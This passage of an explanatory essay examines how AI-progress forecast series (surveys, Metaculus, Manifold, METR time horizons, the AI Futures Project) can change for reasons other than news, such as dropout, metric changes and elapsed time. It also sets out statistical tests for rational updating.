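| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the first two rows from the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. It reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

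Matching people across waves matters because a panel's average can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 experts expect level 8.2 and 40 expect 7.4, for an average of 7.88. If 20 of the 40 drop out before the next wave, the average rises to 8.0. That increase of 0.12 is more than half of the rise the institute measured among experts.

Matching also makes small changes easier to detect. Let s be the standard deviation of the forecasts in each wave, n the number of people, and ρ the correlation between a person's two answers. The standard error of the average change is

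s × √( 2(1 − ρ) / n )

The correlation ρ between answers in the two waves is zero for two separate samples of n people. If the same n people answer both times and ρ is 0.8, the variance of the estimated change is a fifth as large, so surveying 264 people twice measures the change as precisely as surveying two separate samples of 1,320.

The institute's percentages allow a rough estimate of the noise. If individual changes followed a bell curve, with 15% above +1 and 11% below −1, their standard deviation would be about 0.9 levels. The average of 132 such changes, half the matched group, would have a standard error of 0.08, so the experts' rise of 0.20 is unlikely to be chance. The curve fits only loosely, though, since it implies an average rise of 0.08, less than either group's.

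The panelists' most likely levels moved more than their averages. Among matched experts, the share who put the most probability on level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice was level 7 in 2025, at 38%, and level 8 in 2026, at 43%. Comparing most likely levels can exaggerate small changes. If a panelist goes from 36% on level 7 and 34% on level 8 to 34% and 36%, her most likely level changes from 7 to 8, but her expected level rises by just 0.02.

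The 264 people in the comparison may not represent everyone who started. At least 75 of the 339 experts are missing, and people who lose interest in a monthly AI survey may differ from those who stay. Those who stay also get practice at forecasting. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, so someone who answered every wave had probably spent over four hours on other AI forecasts before being asked the same question again.

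The Forecasting Research Institute's ninth survey wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI. The highlights in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) include no repeated question, and the institute planned to devote the next wave to AI's benefits. In September it also started a series without human respondents. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which a group of language models forecasts catastrophic risks in close to real time. Using models avoids dropout and survey fatigue, but developers replace them every few months, and a new model is in effect a new panelist.

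### AI Digest's yearly survey

AI Digest runs its survey as a recurring series that anyone can join. Epoch AI, which analysed the 2025 edition with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, counts 421 forecasters. AI Digest recruited them mainly through posts on X and its newsletter. Of the forecasters, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of that group had five years or less. Three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction.

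| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
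| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Only 111 to 149 people gave a usable interval on each question. Across the seven questions, an average of 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, which is close to the intended 80%. That is encouraging, but seven outcomes from one year can't show much about calibration. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so its interval figure may refer to the old value.)

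Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels for its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

The apparent near-perfect accuracy on FrontierMath comes from combining two groups with opposite errors. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 of the people on the leaderboard made their forecasts before o3 and 275 afterwards. The earlier group's median was about 30% below the outcome and the later group's about 10% above it. A survey that stays open through a major release is in effect two waves, so organisers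 should record the date of every answer.

The 2026 edition closed on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's doubling time, revenues, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. Its results won't be known until the end-of-year figures are available.

Comparing the two editions will be harder than comparing two waves of a panel. In 2025, participants who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, though neither group was clearly more accurate. If the 2026 survey attracted more people with that view, its medians would be higher for that reason alone. Comparing the forecasts of returning participants would partly solve this problem. Ajeya Cotra, for example, came third in 2025 and also published forecasts for 2026.

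### Four editions of the AI Impacts survey

For each edition, the table shows the year in which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance that machines can do every task, and the year in which it reached a 50% chance that they can take over every occupation.

| Year of survey | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
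| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecast date for every task moved 19 years earlier, but the time left until that date shrank by 27 years because eight years passed between the surveys. The date is therefore better for comparing forecasts, and the time left is better for judging how long there is to prepare.

Publication dates can also mislead. AI Impacts ran its third survey in October 2023 and published it in January 2024, but ran its fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The forecast moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the surveys. Plotted by publication date, the same change would be spread over 32 months and look less than half as fast.

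According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all its questions were identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The respondents are a bigger problem than the questions. For the latest edition, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

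AI Impacts thinks this sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues. If those researchers expect advanced AI sooner than academics do, the trend in the table understates how far the field as a whole has moved. A change in which researchers reply could distort the trend in either direction.

AI Digest's 2025 survey shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. It covered the same milestone as AI Impacts' 2024 edition at around the same time, but half of its participants expected the milestone by 2030, 12 years before AI Impacts' estimate of 2042. That gap is as large as the biggest shift between two AI Impacts editions, from 2059 to 2047. Some of it may come from how the figures are calculated, since AI Impacts averages fitted curves while AI Digest reports a median, but most of it probably reflects who reads AI Digest's newsletter.

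*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used both designs, surveying some of the 2016 respondents again in late 2019 along with new ones. The new respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, similar to the 2016 result. The returning respondents moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076. Asking the same people again reduces noise only if enough of them respond, and this panel was small, so its 14-year shift wasn't statistically significant.

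How organisers process the answers can also move the dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) separates fitting a distribution to each person's answers from combining those distributions. Suppose three people give a milestone a 90%, 40% and 20% chance of happening by 2040. The mean is 50%, so the combined forecast reaches even odds in 2040. The median is 40%, which would put that date later. If organisers switched from the mean to the median between editions, the result would look like a change of opinion.

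Grace and colleagues recalculated the date from AI Impacts' 2022 survey as 2060 instead of 2059 after changing their code and data cleaning. Sarma and colleagues therefore describe a 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the original dates are 12 years apart.

### How a series breaks

Answers from before and after a series break can look comparable when they aren't. METR's time horizon series had several breaks in 2026. METR replaced version 1.0 of its measurements with version 1.1, which showed a faster trend, and the AI Futures Project gave this as one reason for revising its forecasts. A modelling correction in March cut some horizons by as much as a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at four months per doubling. In November, METR added longer tasks, which changed the measurement again.

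A benchmark can also change while its name stays the same. A July 2025 update to OSWorld changed most of its tasks, and about a tenth of them rely on live data from the web. Participants in AI Digest's survey therefore forecast scores on a different set of tasks from the one that produced the outcome. On RE-Bench, the final score came from only five of the seven tasks. The theoretical maximum averages 1.82 over all seven, but over five it could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing.

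OpenAI measured FrontierMath's starting value, 24% for o3, but the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose own best figure for o3 was 18.7%. Progress over the year was 17 points from OpenAI's starting value and 22 points from Epoch AI's. The 2026 correction to FrontierMath's problem set further complicates the comparison. If a tenth of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that solves 80% of the problems may score only 72%, and fixing the keys would raise its score by eight points.

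A forecasting question can become impossible to settle if the thing it asks about is discontinued. AI Digest had asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion from medium to high, and the median forecast was 40%. OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so AI Digest couldn't settle the question. The missing result also affects how the other risk forecasts are judged. If OpenAI had kept the category and left the level at medium, the average Brier score on the four questions would have been 0.233, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to each. If it had raised the level, the average would have been 0.283.

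The annulled Metaculus question about a US government finding on 10²⁶ FLOP probably failed in a similar way. Metaculus annulled the question, which had 32 forecasters, on 20 January 2025, almost a year before it was due to close. On the same day, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required developers to report training runs of that size to the government. Without the order, it was no longer clear that any official would make such a finding.

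Errors in the background information are harder to spot because the question doesn't change. AI Digest's starting figure for AI companies' revenue, $4.7 billion, used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the end-of-year total at about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the $6.4 billion total gives $19.2 billion, and multiplying it by 3.4, the median forecast's growth factor, gives $21.8 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for between about a fifth and two-fifths of the $14.4 billion miss, and actual growth of nearly five times accounts for the rest.

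The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. It showed them a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a study, and later took 4.1% from a new version. The median forecast for 2030, 18%, is nine times the first value but only about four times the second. If the institute asks again and shows 4.1%, some panelists may raise their forecasts just because they see a higher number.

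### Repairing the series

A *successor clause* sets out in advance how a question resolves if its metric changes. For example, Manifold's market on METR's doubling time, which copies a question from AI Digest's 2026 survey, will use an updated task suite if METR releases one that is clearly a successor, with comparable difficulty at the same task length. Someone still has to judge whether the longer tasks from November meet that condition. A better clause would name that person and specify which figure counts if METR publishes results from both suites or corrects a figure after the deadline.

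The most useful remedy is an *overlap*, in which the organisers measure the same models on both versions. Suppose three models came out five months apart and have these time horizons:

| Model | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Second | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Third | 4 hours | 6.25 hours |

On the old suite the horizon doubles every five months, and on the new one every 3.8 months. The average ratio between the suites is 1.25, but multiplying every old value by 1.25 would leave the doubling time at five months, so it can't be the right conversion. A straight line through the logarithms fits all three models:

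log₂(new) = a + b × log₂(old), with a = 0 and b = 1.32

An old forecast of 8 hours converts to 15.6 hours with this line and 10 hours with the constant ratio. Both conversions are uncertain at that length because the overlap ends at 4 hours. Adding more models to the overlap, especially strong ones, would reduce the uncertainty.

Restating old forecasts on the new scale works well for quantiles. If a forecaster put 25% of her probability below 4 hours on the old suite, her restated forecast puts 25% below 6.25 hours on the new one. Averages can't be converted directly. An even chance of 2 or 8 hours has an average of 5 hours, which converts to 8.4, but converting 2 and 8 first and then averaging gives 9.1. The conversion is itself uncertain, so the restated range should be somewhat wider.

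Restating a forecast is safest when the original answers are still available and only the calculation has changed, as with AI Impacts' 2022 survey. The result is much less certain when the background information was wrong. Nobody in AI Digest's survey forecast $21.8 billion, and participants who had seen the correct, higher starting figure might have expected slower growth. An organiser who restates a forecast like this should publish the original next to it.

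Surveys can also overlap their respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute could show a random half of its panel the 2% starting value and the other half 4.1%, and AI Impacts could invite a few hundred earlier respondents along with its new sample. For the dashboard of language models, the institute could run the old and new models side by side for a month before replacing a model.

If no overlap is possible, the series has to be split. The old series ends at its last valid answer, a new one starts, and no line connects them. OpenAI's persuasion category has to be split this way because nothing replaced it. For OSWorld, the scores before and after July 2025 would be treated as two separate benchmarks, unless someone reran the older models on the new tasks. The median forecast of 60% would then have no outcome on the tasks the forecasters had in mind.

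## What a change in a forecast series shows

Even in a series with no breaks, forecasts can change for reasons other than AI progress. The forecaster may have changed the model behind the number, or different people may have answered. Time may have passed without the event, which moves dates later. Some changes are only noise, such as a careless entry or one large bet in a market with little trading. People usually read a change as news, though, and if the median date for a capability moves two years earlier, they assume that AI has come closer to it.

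A forecaster can also change her mind without learning anything new. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes Ajeya Cotra as saying that one early revision of her AI timelines came mostly from "thinking about things more and talking about them with people". The commenter found it a little suspicious that the revision went in the same direction as the general mood. A revision like this mostly shows that the old forecast needed more work, and very little about AI.

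### A year without the event

Suppose a forecaster thinks that an event has the same chance of happening every year, and her median date is five years away. If r is the yearly chance,

(1 − r)⁵ = 0.5, so r = 12.9%

A year passes and the event doesn't happen. She still thinks the chance is 12.9% a year, so her median date is still five years away, which is a year later than before. On a chart of median dates, she seems to have lost confidence, although her yearly estimate hasn't changed.

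The size of the slip depends on the shape of her forecast. If it is a bell curve centred five years away with a standard deviation of two years, she gave the event only a 2% chance of happening in the first year. A year without the event then moves her median later by about three weeks.

The slip can also be longer than a year. Suppose she thinks the event is either fairly easy, with a 30% chance each year, or hard, with a 3.5% chance each year, and she considers both equally likely. Her median is again five years away. After a year without the event, she considers "hard" more likely, and her new median is six and a half years away. Her median date has slipped by two and a half years in one year, and again the only news was that the event hadn't happened.

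### Five readings of one Metaculus question

Archived copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) show how this works on a real series. One copy, archived in November 2025, gives a median of 12 November 2027, but the table leaves it out because its text is probably older than its archive date. It lists only 1,516 forecasters, while a copy from July 2025 lists 1,663, and the number of people who have ever answered shouldn't fall.

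| Date of copy | Middle half of the forecast | Median | Months away | Chance by 2 May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 28 December 2025 to 9 May 2030 | 2 May 2027 | 21.5 | 50% |
| 31 August 2025 | 9 January 2026 to 5 June 2030 | 19 April 2027 | 19.6 | 50% |
| 30 October 2025 | not shown | 17 October 2027 | 23.6 | unknown |
| 20 June 2026 | 11 November 2026 to March 2032 | 23 June 2028 | 24.1 | 32% |
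| 26 October 2026 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | 3 September 2027 | 10.3 | 41% |

The last column shows the estimated probability, in each later copy, that the event happens by the median date from July 2025. The estimates assume that probability is spread evenly between neighbouring quartiles.

The median for a question written by the user Anthony slipped by eight months between the October 2025 and June 2026 copies, which are just under eight months apart. A constant yearly chance would produce the same shift, so it may look as if nothing happened apart from time passing.

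In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters put a quarter of their probability before the end of 2025 and another quarter after May 2030. If no system announced by June 2026 met the criteria, removing the dates that had passed and scaling the remaining probability up to 100% would put the median around the spring of 2029. The actual median in June 2026 was almost a year earlier.

By this standard, the crowd had become more optimistic about AI progress even though its median date had moved later. But forecasts that nobody had updated could produce the same result, and the copies show only the combined forecast, so they can't be used to rule this out.

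From June to October 2026, the median forecast date moved earlier by almost ten months. The passage of time without the event can't have moved it earlier, so the cause must be news, a changed crowd or noise. The number of forecasters rose only from about 1,700 to 1,800, but Metaculus has traditionally given recent forecasts more weight, so a fairly small group of active users could have moved the median.

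A linked question helps rule out some causes of a change. The median for the first general AI system was June 2033 in October 2025, February 2033 in June 2026 and November 2030 in October 2026. A quirk in the weak system's criteria would have moved the forecast on only one of the two questions, so news or a change in the crowd that affected both is more likely.

The quartiles show which part of the forecast changed. Between June and October, the 25% quantile moved only seven weeks earlier, while the 75% quantile moved 28 months earlier. The change came mostly from forecasters giving less probability to slow scenarios. The median moved ten months earlier, which sounds much more dramatic than the rise in their probability of a weakly general system by 2 May 2027, from about 32% to 41%.

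Larger moves have happened before. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the median was January 2026, compared with October 2042 about a year earlier and 2050 in early 2020. By July 2025 the median had moved 16 months later, to May 2027. January 2026 passed with the question still open.

### Why a good forecast shouldn't drift

A forecaster who expects to give an event 60% next month should give it 60% now, because she already has whatever reason she has for expecting the change. Her probability today must therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later:

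average of pₜ₊₁, given what she knows today = pₜ

This doesn't mean that the probability is equally likely to rise and fall. Take the forecaster with the constant yearly chance and fix the deadline at five years from now, so that her probability is 50%. There is a 12.9% chance that the event happens within a year, which takes the probability to 100%. Otherwise only four years remain, and the probability falls to 42.6%. The average is

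0.129 × 100% + 0.871 × 42.6% = 50%

So she should expect her probability to fall most of the time and occasionally jump to 100%. Anyone following the question while it is open sees only the falls, so a gradual decline in the forecast chance of AGI by 2030 is not evidence of bias as long as AGI hasn't arrived.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event but not to median dates, which can slip predictably, as hers does. Before looking for drift in a series of medians, it's best to convert them into probabilities for one fixed date, as in the last column of the Metaculus table.

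A run of revisions in one direction can be a warning sign, but only if the run is long. The AI Impacts date for machines doing every task moved earlier three times in a row. If moves in either direction were equally likely, three moves would all go the same way one time in four, and the respondents also differed between editions. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later and then earlier, as should sometimes happen if its forecasters don't drift. It subtitled its April 2026 revision "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

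### Testing for too much or too little movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the no-drift rule into a test that doesn't require knowing what the forecaster learned. For a yes-or-no question, they define

movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

uncertainty = pₜ(1 − pₜ)

For a rational forecaster, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. In a single step, the difference between the two is

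(2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁)

The forecaster knows the first factor today, and the second factor is zero on average under the no-drift rule, so the product is zero on average too. No uncertainty remains when a question settles, so the expected total movement equals the uncertainty at the start, p₀(1 − p₀).

For a rung at 68%, this is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.22. The total doesn't depend on when news arrives. If the forecast stays at 68% until the outcome, it makes one jump of either 32 or 68 points:

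0.68 × 0.32² + 0.32 × 0.68² = 0.22

Now suppose that halfway through the year the forecast rises to 88%, with probability 60%, or falls to 38%, with probability 40%. That step contributes 0.06 on average and the final jump contributes 0.16, so the total is again 0.22.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of forecasts. A ratio of 1 means that movement matched the fall in uncertainty.

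| Forecasts | Number of events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world events, 2011 to 2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm that estimates who will win a baseball game | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair during sports matches | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Excess movement seems to be a personal trait, since its correlation between the two halves of the year was 0.71 among people with an above-average number of forecasts. Reporting errors could also produce excess movement, but they would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly high.

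Leaving out the smallest bets lowered the Betfair ratio to 1.01. This fits the idea that a busy market cancels some of its participants' excess movement, although the people and events were different.

A forecast can move too much because the forecaster overreacts to news or neglects older evidence. In one simulation, even a forecaster who gave her previous belief 95% of its proper weight moved 14% too much. A forecast can also move too little, because the forecaster underreacts to news or holds on to an early opinion.

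AI forecasters may overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found this pattern in experiments and in betting and financial markets, in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. A single benchmark score is a weak signal about 2030, and a year of unexpectedly fast progress is a much stronger one. If the pattern holds for AI questions, forecasts for distant rungs are likely to move too much after routine releases and too little when the evidence really changes. This is only a guess, because none of the paper's datasets covers AI.

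### How much data the test needs

One AI question is almost never enough to show that a forecaster is irrational. If the forecast for a rung starts at 68%, Augenblick and Rabin's bound lets a reader reject rationality at the 95% level only when movement, the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, exceeds about 2.5. That would take, for example, 28 swings of 30 percentage points each.

Too little movement in a single series doesn't prove that the forecast is faulty, because a forecast that climbs slowly to the right answer moves very little. On Manifold, the rung for a METR horizon above 20 hours went from 90% in February 2026 to 89% in April and 96% in June. Its movement was 0.005 and its uncertainty fell by 0.05. The movement was a tenth of the average that the rule requires, but nothing is wrong with the forecast if the evidence in favor arrived in small steps.

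Pooling questions gives the test more power. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only if total movement across the data is at least 3. Rungs that start at 68% have an expected movement of 0.22 each, so reaching that total would take about fourteen rungs, all on different outcomes. A yearly list of AI questions might have that many, but one surprising model can move the forecasts on most of them at once, so several years of lists would be safer.

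Thin trading can also look like overreaction, because random price errors with a variance of σ² add an average of 2σ² to the movement at each reading. If a price on a quiet market is typically off by 5 points, each reading adds 0.005, and twelve monthly readings add 0.06. For a 68% rung, that would raise movement more than a quarter above the expected 0.22.

The test doesn't work on a series of averages or medians alone, so readers can't apply it to a survey that publishes only its medians. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however much it swings, could come from a rational forecaster if the possible outcomes are extreme enough. If the forecasts also include the spread, a similar rule applies. On average, the squared changes in the expected value must add up to the fall in variance. For a whole ladder, readers can sum the movement over all the brackets.

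### What a whole ladder adds

The table shows a forecast of a time horizon at the end of some year and three possible revisions of it. The original forecast is a bell curve with a median of 16 hours and a standard deviation of one doubling.

| Chance of exceeding | Before | All rungs shift up | Forecast widens | Upper tail grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 98% | almost 100% | 84% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 84% | 98% | 69% | 84% |
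| 16 hours | 50% | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 16% | 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 64 hours | 2% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Median | 16 hours | 32 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |

Readers can distinguish the three revisions by looking at the whole ladder. Those who follow only the median notice the first revision and miss the other two, while those who follow only the 64-hour rung see the same rise from 2% to 16% in all three.

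Different changes in a forecast series suggest different causes. If the forecasts for all the rungs shift toward faster progress, the forecaster probably thinks AI is further along than she had assumed, or is improving faster. A wider forecast suggests she trusts her old method less, perhaps because the measurements have become noisy. A longer upper tail with an unchanged lower half suggests she has started to take one fast scenario seriously, such as AI automating its own development.

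Forecast ranges in a fixed-event series don't usually widen, because forecasters learn more as the date approaches and the variance of a rational forecast falls on average. If a panel's range for the end of 2027 is wider in June than in January, its members either learned something surprising or were too confident in January.

The rise in Manifold's ladder on the Epoch Capabilities Index between March and April 2026 looks like the simple shift. A median estimated from the neighbouring rungs rose from about 172 to 174.

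### A revision on two dates

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, revises a small date ladder for the full automation of AI research and development. Only the two cumulative probabilities come from the post, and the other rows follow from them.

| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
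| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Between the start of 2029 and the start of 2033 | 25% | 30% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |
| Between 2029 and 2033, if not before | 33% | 35% |

The last row shows that the author hardly changed his forecast for the years after 2029, and nearly all of the revision concerns the next few years. A reader who saw only the median would learn that it had moved somewhat past the start of 2033, and might conclude that the author had become a little more pessimistic across the whole forecast.

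The passage of time can explain only a small part of the change, and the rest comes from new information. If he had spread the original 25% evenly over the four years, about eight months without full automation would have lowered his forecast to 22%. He probably gave 2025 much less than an even share, so time explains even less.

The forecast moved later even though progress had sped up. METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But at the start of the year the author had thought a much larger acceleration plausible, as companies scaled up reinforcement learning (training on trial and error), and it hadn't happened. A revision shows how events compared with what the forecaster expected, so a reader who hasn't seen the earlier forecast can easily get its meaning backwards.

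### The AI Futures Project's revisions

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. The project listed its reasons for the change, so readers can sort them by cause.

| Input | Before | After | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's measurements | version 1.0 | version 1.1 | changed metric |
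| Models in the data | earlier models only | Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 added | news |
| Current doubling time of the horizon | 5.5 months | 4 months | changed metric, news and further analysis of old data |
| 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs | 3 years | 1 year | changed judgement, prompted by Opus 4.6 |

The project didn't say how many months each change moved the forecast, but a simple extrapolation gives a rough estimate. It starts from the record 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026, counts 2,000 hours as a working year and keeps the doubling time constant. With the old inputs, the horizon reaches three years in October 2031. Changing only the doubling time brings this forward by 18 months, and changing only the requirement brings it forward by 9. Making both changes brings it forward by 24 months, less than the sum, because a lower requirement saves less time when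 growth is faster.

These dates are later than Kokotajlo's because his model allows AI to speed up its own development, so only the relative sizes of the shifts mean much. They suggest that the doubling time mattered about twice as much as the requirement. The revision by his colleague Eli Lifland also suggests that the doubling time mattered more. Lifland moved his median by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the project mentions no change to his requirement.

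The extrapolation can't separate the effects of new data, METR's new version and reanalysis on the doubling time. To do that, the project would have to rerun its model after each change and publish the resulting date. The order of the changes would affect the size of each effect, but readers would learn how much of the revision would have remained if METR had kept version 1.0.

Opus 4.6 also counts more than once in the forecast. It is among the new models, it helped to lower the doubling time, and Kokotajlo reduced the requirement because of it. METR's estimate of its 50% horizon was very uncertain, and if that estimate was too high, all three changes were too large. The project had other evidence. For example, annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after the agent's release. The project also compared events with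 its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and judged that progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace would produce an Automated Coder in 2028.

The project's next revision hardly moved the dates, but much had changed underneath. Its model no longer relied only on time horizons. It also used company revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that the factor was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20:

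log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months

This puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028, close to his April median. He was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer. Their agreement only modestly supports the date, because he chose the inputs for all three and already had a date in mind. The project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

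The project also changed the question. It had not been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed that governments wouldn't. From then on, all dates assumed that AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible. Someone who had previously allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date even without any news.

In November the forecasters moved their dates earlier again, partly because of a new METR report. Their update centres on a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, so its 2027 dates don't belong in the same series as the Automated Coder dates from April.

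### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

Cotra's forecasts for 2026, published on 14 January, gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence, but she went higher because growth might have sped up recently. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

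The record was 4 hours and 49 minutes when she made the first forecast. Reaching 24 hours by the end of December would take 2.3 doublings, or one every five months. Then METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. With ten months left and the same doubling time, the horizon would reach about 48 hours by the end of the year, so the new result alone doubles her forecast. To get from 48 hours to 100, she also had to expect faster growth, with a doubling about every 3.3 months.

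Noise could explain part of the new result. At the pace Cotra originally forecast, the record would have been 6.8 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, which is above the lower end of METR's interval, 5.3 hours. Cotra didn't take the figure of 12 hours literally and gave more weight to the details. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take people over 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

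She expected faster growth partly because a month-long project is easier to divide into pieces than an hour-long one. If AI agents can do the pieces and coordinate them, they may progress quickly from 80-hour tasks to much larger projects. This argument doesn't depend on any measurement from February, so she could have allowed for it in January.

The bell curve fitted to her January quantiles gave more than 100 hours only about a 1% chance. The no-drift rule limits how often such a reversal can happen. For a rational forecaster,

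chance that a probability starting at p ever reaches q ≤ p / q

A rung forecast at 1% should therefore rise to 50% at most one time in fifty. Either Cotra was unlucky or her January forecast was too narrow. Two things weaken the case that it was too narrow. First, her January forecast was about what METR would report, while her March guess was about what METR would find if it could measure such long tasks, which she doubted it could. Second, many people publish forecasts for 2026, so we should expect a few one-in-fifty reversals, and those attract attention.

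In January, she gave a 10% chance in Planned Obsolescence that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. Other forecasters then told her this seemed a bit high, including some who generally expected faster progress than she did. In March she wrote that 10% felt about right again. If she had answered a survey in February, she might have given a lower number, and the series would have shown a fall and then a rise, although her two posts show no change.
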